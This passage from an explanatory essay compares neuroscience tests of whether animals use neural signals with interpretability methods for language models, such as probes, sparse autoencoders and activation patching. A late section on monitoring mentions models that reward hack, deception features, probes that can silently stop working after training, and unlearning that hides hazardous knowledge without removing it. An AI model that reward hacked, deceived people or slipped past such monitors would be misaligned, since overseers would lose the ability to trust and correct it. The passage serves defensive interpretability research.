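| Spike counts indicate the right surface | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Spike counts indicate the wrong surface | 32 | 8 | 80% |

The two codes are equally informative about the surface, but only errors in the spike times predict the rat's errors. A simple measure of this link is the share of trials on which the decoder and the rat are both right, which is 72 per cent for spike times and 64 per cent for spike counts. Two unrelated success rates of 80 per cent would also give 64 per cent, since $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

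Researchers have to make this comparison separately for each stimulus. Suppose the decoder and the rat are each right 95 per cent of the time for rough surfaces and 65 per cent for smooth ones, with no link between their errors on either surface. Over all trials, the rat would be right 83 per cent of the time when the decoder was right and 69 per cent when it was wrong, only because rough surfaces are easier for both.

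*Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* gives a more general definition, based on the decomposition into redundant, unique and synergistic information. For a stimulus $S$, a neural response $R$ and a choice $C$,

$$II = \min\big\{\,SI(C;\{S,R\}),\; SI(S;\{C,R\})\,\big\}.$$

The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share. The second is the information about the stimulus that the choice and the response share. Intersection information is the smaller of the two, which prevents a false positive. Suppose a tone is present on half of the trials, a neuron fires at random on half of them, and a mouse licks only when there is a tone and the neuron fires. The first term is then 0.31 bits, because the tone and the neuron each help predict the lick. But the neuron carries no information about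 the tone, so the second term and the intersection information are both zero. *MINT*, a toolbox for analyses of this kind, demonstrates the measure on neurons in the auditory cortex of mice discriminating tones.

Intersection information is still a correlation. When a rat pays less attention, its neurons may encode the surface less well, and its decision may separately get worse. Neurons that the rat doesn't use can also show this correlation if their noise is correlated with that of neurons it does use. *A continuum of invariant sensory and behavioral-context perceptual coding* compared correct trials with errors for 1,253 neurons in a touch area of the monkey cortex. On error trials, these neurons carried less information about a stimulus that the monkey had to remember. One would expect this if the monkey used these neurons, but also if its attention had lapsed.

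### Whether animals use precise spike times

Panzeri and colleagues describe a study by Zuo and colleagues that applied this approach to whisker touch. The animals were more likely to identify a texture correctly when the millisecond-precise spike times in their somatosensory (touch) cortex indicated that texture. Spike counts at a resolution of tens of milliseconds had a much weaker link to the animals' choices.

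Mazzoni, Zuo and colleagues (2013) point out in *Spike timing in rat somatosensory cortex contributes to behavior* that such analyses are difficult because experiments provide few trials for the number of possible spike patterns. Ten bins allow 1,024 patterns. With 200 trials, many patterns would occur only once, and each of those would appear to identify its texture perfectly even if the spikes were random. This bias favours timing codes over counts, so researchers have to correct for it.

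Luna and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in another study of somatosensory cortex, finding that firing rates over several tens of milliseconds matched discrimination performance better than millisecond-precise spike times did. The difference may lie in the tasks. In *Short Time-Scale Sensory Coding in S1 during Discrimination of Whisker Vibrotactile Sequences*, McGuire, Telian and colleagues (2016) trained rats to discriminate sequences of whisker movements. The sequences varied in the details of single impulses, lasting 5 to 20 milliseconds, and in mean speed over 150 milliseconds. The rats appeared to use mean speed, but 52 per cent of the recorded neurons encoded the sequences at timescales of 20 milliseconds or less. Only 17 per cent, mostly in a deep layer, showed a slow increase in firing during the sequence, and these neurons didn't effectively add up the impulses. Most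 of the fine timing encoded in this area therefore appeared unnecessary for the task.

In primates, both firing rate and spike timing seem to contribute to perception. *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* used neural responses to predict how different two vibrations would feel. Firing rates alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.41, and adding spike timing raised it to 0.67. For textures, *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* found that rate and timing together predicted perception better than either alone. But the texture study compared recordings from monkeys with judgements by people, so it could not test whether errors in an individual's neural responses led to errors in that individual's perception.

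Some recordings contain far more information than behaviour reveals. According to Panzeri and colleagues, Stringer and colleagues decoded stimuli from neural activity more accurately than the animals could discriminate them. Other studies found that the direction in population space that best predicts an animal's choice differs from the one that best predicts the stimulus, so later neurons may combine the available signals poorly. The decision itself may also add noise, and an experimenter can optimise a decoder for a single distinction that the animal rarely needs. The dispute about whether information in V1 levels off as researchers add neurons to the analysis is therefore about what an ideal decoder could extract, which may be far more than the mouse uses.

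### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe works when some weighted sum of activations separates the cases. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) restricted its probes to $k$ MLP neurons and varied $k$ to study how widely a language model spreads a property. The three kinds of distributed code from the first section would give different results. The table shows the best possible accuracy for detecting French. In the shared code, each of the three properties is present in half of the texts, independently of the others.

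| Code | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: three copies, each wrong for 10% of texts | 90% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Shared: French, poetry and law overlap in three units | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Synergistic: French is the exclusive-or of two units | 50% | 75% | – |

In the redundant code, a probe on one unit performs well, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that only that unit carries the information. The probe also doesn't show which copy the next layer uses. In the shared code, the probe has to include enough units to subtract the other properties. A linear probe cannot fully read the synergistic code, for the reason given in the first section.

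A more powerful decoder can read some codes that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute things that the model doesn't. If a model represents two numbers separately and never multiplies them, a large decoder could still learn to output their product from the model's activations. A linear probe is less likely to do this, which is a good reason to use one even though it misses some codes.

### What a sparse autoencoder can miss

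A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers can use it to find properties they had not thought of. It rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which cannot be negative. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimised

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

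The first term penalises errors and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. According to Klindt and colleagues, such methods can find a network's real features provided that the features add together linearly and only a few are present at once.

The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had up to 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. A researcher who looks only at the features may therefore miss up to 35 per cent of the variance.

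The method was designed for shared codes. If three units carry identical copies of one property, training tends to merge the copies into one feature. A single feature of length 1 that points equally along all three units needs a strength of about 1.7 to reproduce the pattern (1, 1, 1), while three separate features need a total strength of 3. The merged feature gives a shorter description, but it does not show whether a later layer reads only one of the copies.

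For the synergistic code, an autoencoder with one feature per unit can reproduce all four patterns of the exclusive-or, but neither feature stands for French. Adding a third feature for the pattern (1, 1) lowers the average penalty from 1 to 0.85, because the first two features now need to be active only when the other unit is off. Each of these two features then covers half of the French texts. A researcher who labelled features one at a time would find two apparently unrelated groups of texts and could easily miss that together they make up all the French texts.

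### Copying activations between runs

Neither method shows whether the model uses the information the researcher has found. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations, then run it on "The capital of Italy is" and replace some activations with the stored ones. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. If a patch changes the difference in the second run from −4 to −1, it has moved it three eighths of the way to its value in the first run.

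Patching a single unit can still mislead. The table applies it to the same three codes, with the readout unchanged in each case.

| Code | Original text | Patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, majority vote | French: (1, 1, 1) | Unit 1 from an English text: 0 | (0, 1, 1), still French |
| Shared | French poem: (1, 2, 1) | Unit 2 from a text with none of the three properties: 0 | (1, 0, 1), a legal text |
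| Synergistic | French: (0, 1) | Unit 1 from another French text: 1 | (1, 1), not French |

In the redundant code, the patch has no effect because the other two units still form a majority, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that unit 1 plays no part. In the shared code, the patch removes both French and poetry and creates a legal text that neither run contained. In the synergistic code, copying a unit between two French texts changes the result to not French. This last effect is a warning sign, because a unit that represented French by itself would have the same value in both texts.

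Patching several units together solves the first and third problems. For the shared code, a researcher can edit a direction instead of a unit. Subtracting the French pattern (1, 1, 0) from the activity for the French poem leaves (0, 1, 1), the pattern for poetry alone. But the researcher has to know the right direction, and finding it often depends on a probe or an autoencoder.

A patch can also produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. If the three redundant units agreed on every text, (0, 1, 1) would be such a combination, and the later layers' response to it might be poor evidence of how they usually work.

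### Six levels of claim

Some methods support stronger claims than others, and Shi and colleagues sort these claims into six levels. The examples in the last column apply these levels to a "French" feature.

| Level | What a researcher has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better with the activations than a chosen predictor does without them | A decoder beats always guessing "not French" |
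| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.95 |
| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale | It finds the direction that the designer gave to "French" in a toy model |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour | The model writes equally good French from an autoencoder's output |
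| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Removing the direction makes the model switch to English, through the layers thought to read it |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions that played no part in developing it | It predicts which unfamiliar texts will make the model switch language |

A higher level does not necessarily include those below it. A later layer can respond to a feature without recovering its value accurately, so a feature may be causally important even when it fails a strict test at level 2. Level 2 also does not imply level 3, because an accurate decoder may combine several directions without identifying any of them. Level 4 does not imply level 6, because a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour on the tested texts through a different computation.

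The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku covers most of this scale. It includes an accurate probe for the character count (level 2), edits that changed the line breaks (level 5) and the "@@" illusion (level 6). Intersection information has no exact place on the scale. It is stronger evidence of use than an accurate decoder, but without an intervention it falls short of level 5.

A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This fits the opening example, in which a perfectly decodable unit had no influence because nothing read it.

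### Networks with the same features can look different

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by giving both the same inputs and measuring how similar their activity is. One common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activity in one system also do so in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method can give a low score even when both systems represent exactly the same features.

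Suppose two networks each represent French, poetry, law and chess in two dimensions.

| Feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Poetry | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Law | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Chess | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

When only one feature is present, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly in either network. But a French text and a poem produce opposite activations in A and perpendicular ones in B. Let $G_a$ and $G_b$ be the tables of dot products between feature directions in each network. If the features vary independently and by equal amounts, the similarity score is approximately

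$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

which is 0.5 for these two networks. Now take two networks with four dimensions each, one for every feature. If they share three features and differ in the fourth, they score 0.75. The pair with fewer features in common therefore looks more alike. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with many features.

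For two networks that place $n$ features in $m$ dimensions at random, the expected score is roughly $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is only about 0.09. Two other standard measures, linear regression and centered kernel alignment, behave similarly.

Liu and colleagues then recovered the features before comparing the networks. When they trained the decoder on the true features, the match returned to nearly 1, as long as few enough features were present at once. An ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained only on the activations, restored most of the match. Recovering the features therefore makes it possible to compare what the networks represent separately from how they arrange it.

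They also tested pretrained image networks, including DINO and CLIP. For most pairs and layers, recovered features from one network predicted the other's activations better than raw activations did. This evidence is weaker because the researchers trained the autoencoders jointly, with an objective that favored predicting the other network. The recovered code also had twice as many dimensions as the activations, which gives a regression more predictors. The simulations alone still show that a low similarity score between a brain region and an artificial network is poor evidence that they represent different things.

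### Measuring synergy in a language model

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured synergistic information in language models about the later activity of attention heads, not about a property of the text such as whether it is in French. To find out whether a model encodes such a property synergistically, a researcher would have to decompose the information that two units carry about the property, then check whether the model's answers depend on the synergistic part.

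The result would also depend on the texts. In the exclusive-or code, two units carry one bit of purely synergistic information if all four patterns are equally common. If the researcher uses only texts for which the first unit is 0, the second unit alone determines whether the text is French, and the measured synergy falls to zero even though the network is unchanged. Researchers should therefore vary the inputs before treating measured synergy as a property of the model.

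### Detecting harmful text

A monitor that scans a model's activations for signs of danger only has to find information that reliably accompanies the danger, whether or not the model uses that information. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes of this kind for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested whether individual MLP neurons could serve as detectors without extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the texts that activated them, automated descriptions of them, and their contributions to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained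 on labelled examples.

A company that has labelled examples of the harm it wants to detect should normally train a classifier. MLP neurons are more useful when no such examples exist, as with a new kind of misuse. They can also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing each neuron before and after further training helped uncover hidden behaviours.

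Sparse autoencoders involve a similar trade-off. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread compared classifiers for harmful questions about biological weapons. Classifiers built on autoencoder features could match those built on raw activations, but they were more complicated, and the note recommends raw activations where accuracy matters most.

A detector's label can also suggest more than its signal supports. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found features for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies differs from lying. A "deception" feature could be active because a user has asked about a fraud case. To test whether it indicates that the model is deceiving someone, researchers need examples in which the topic and the model's conduct vary independently.

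An accurate monitor may stop working after further training if the model doesn't use the signal that the monitor reads. Suppose a probe reads one of two copies of a "harmful request" feature, and only the other copy affects the model's response. Training could then change the first copy without hurting the model's performance, and nothing in the model's behaviour would show that the monitor had failed. Training is probably less likely to remove a signal by accident if the model uses it, though the signal could still change form. This is a practical reason to test whether the model uses the signal, as well as whether the monitor is accurate.

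The reverse error is to conclude that a model no longer contains information because it has stopped using it. Shone and Dunlap examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test of the model's answers alone would count these methods as successful, even though someone might still find a way to recover the knowledge.

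### What full access makes possible

AI researchers can routinely record every unit in a language model whose weights are available, whereas neuroscientists usually record a small sample of the relevant neurons and have to infer the rest. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* (Wohrer and Machens, 2015) presents a way to estimate how many neurons a decision draws on, and over what period, from how neural activity and behaviour vary together. The method has to treat three cases separately, depending on whether the experimenter records the whole population, a sample larger than the group the animal uses, or a sample smaller than that group.

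AI researchers can also repeat an input exactly. If they run the same text twice and change one activation in the second run, any difference in the output beyond rounding error comes from that change. A neuroscientist would have to average over many trials to separate an intervention's effect from ordinary variation.

However, exact repetition removes the random errors that intersection information relies on. A researcher has to compare different texts instead, and some will be harder than others for both the probe and the model. The earlier problem with rough and smooth surfaces is worse here because every text is a different stimulus, but direct edits avoid it.

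The largest advantage of testing this in AI systems rather than animals is that researchers can edit any activation. Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on how animals use spike timing is observational. Neighbouring neurons can respond to a stimulus at different times, so stimulating them all together changes the information in unpredictable ways. Some experimenters instead change a circuit that controls timing. In one study, a group of deep-layer neurons in the whisker cortex affected the precision of the timing code and also influenced how quickly animals reacted in a texture task. But these neurons could have affected reaction time through something other than the timing code.

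In a language model, researchers can change one activation at one token without changing any other activation at that layer, but they can't test every combination. The 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. At a thousand tests per second, removing each pair once on a single text would take more than three years, and a synergistic code could involve three or more neurons. Researchers must therefore choose which combinations to test, and a hypothesis about the form of the code can narrow the choice.
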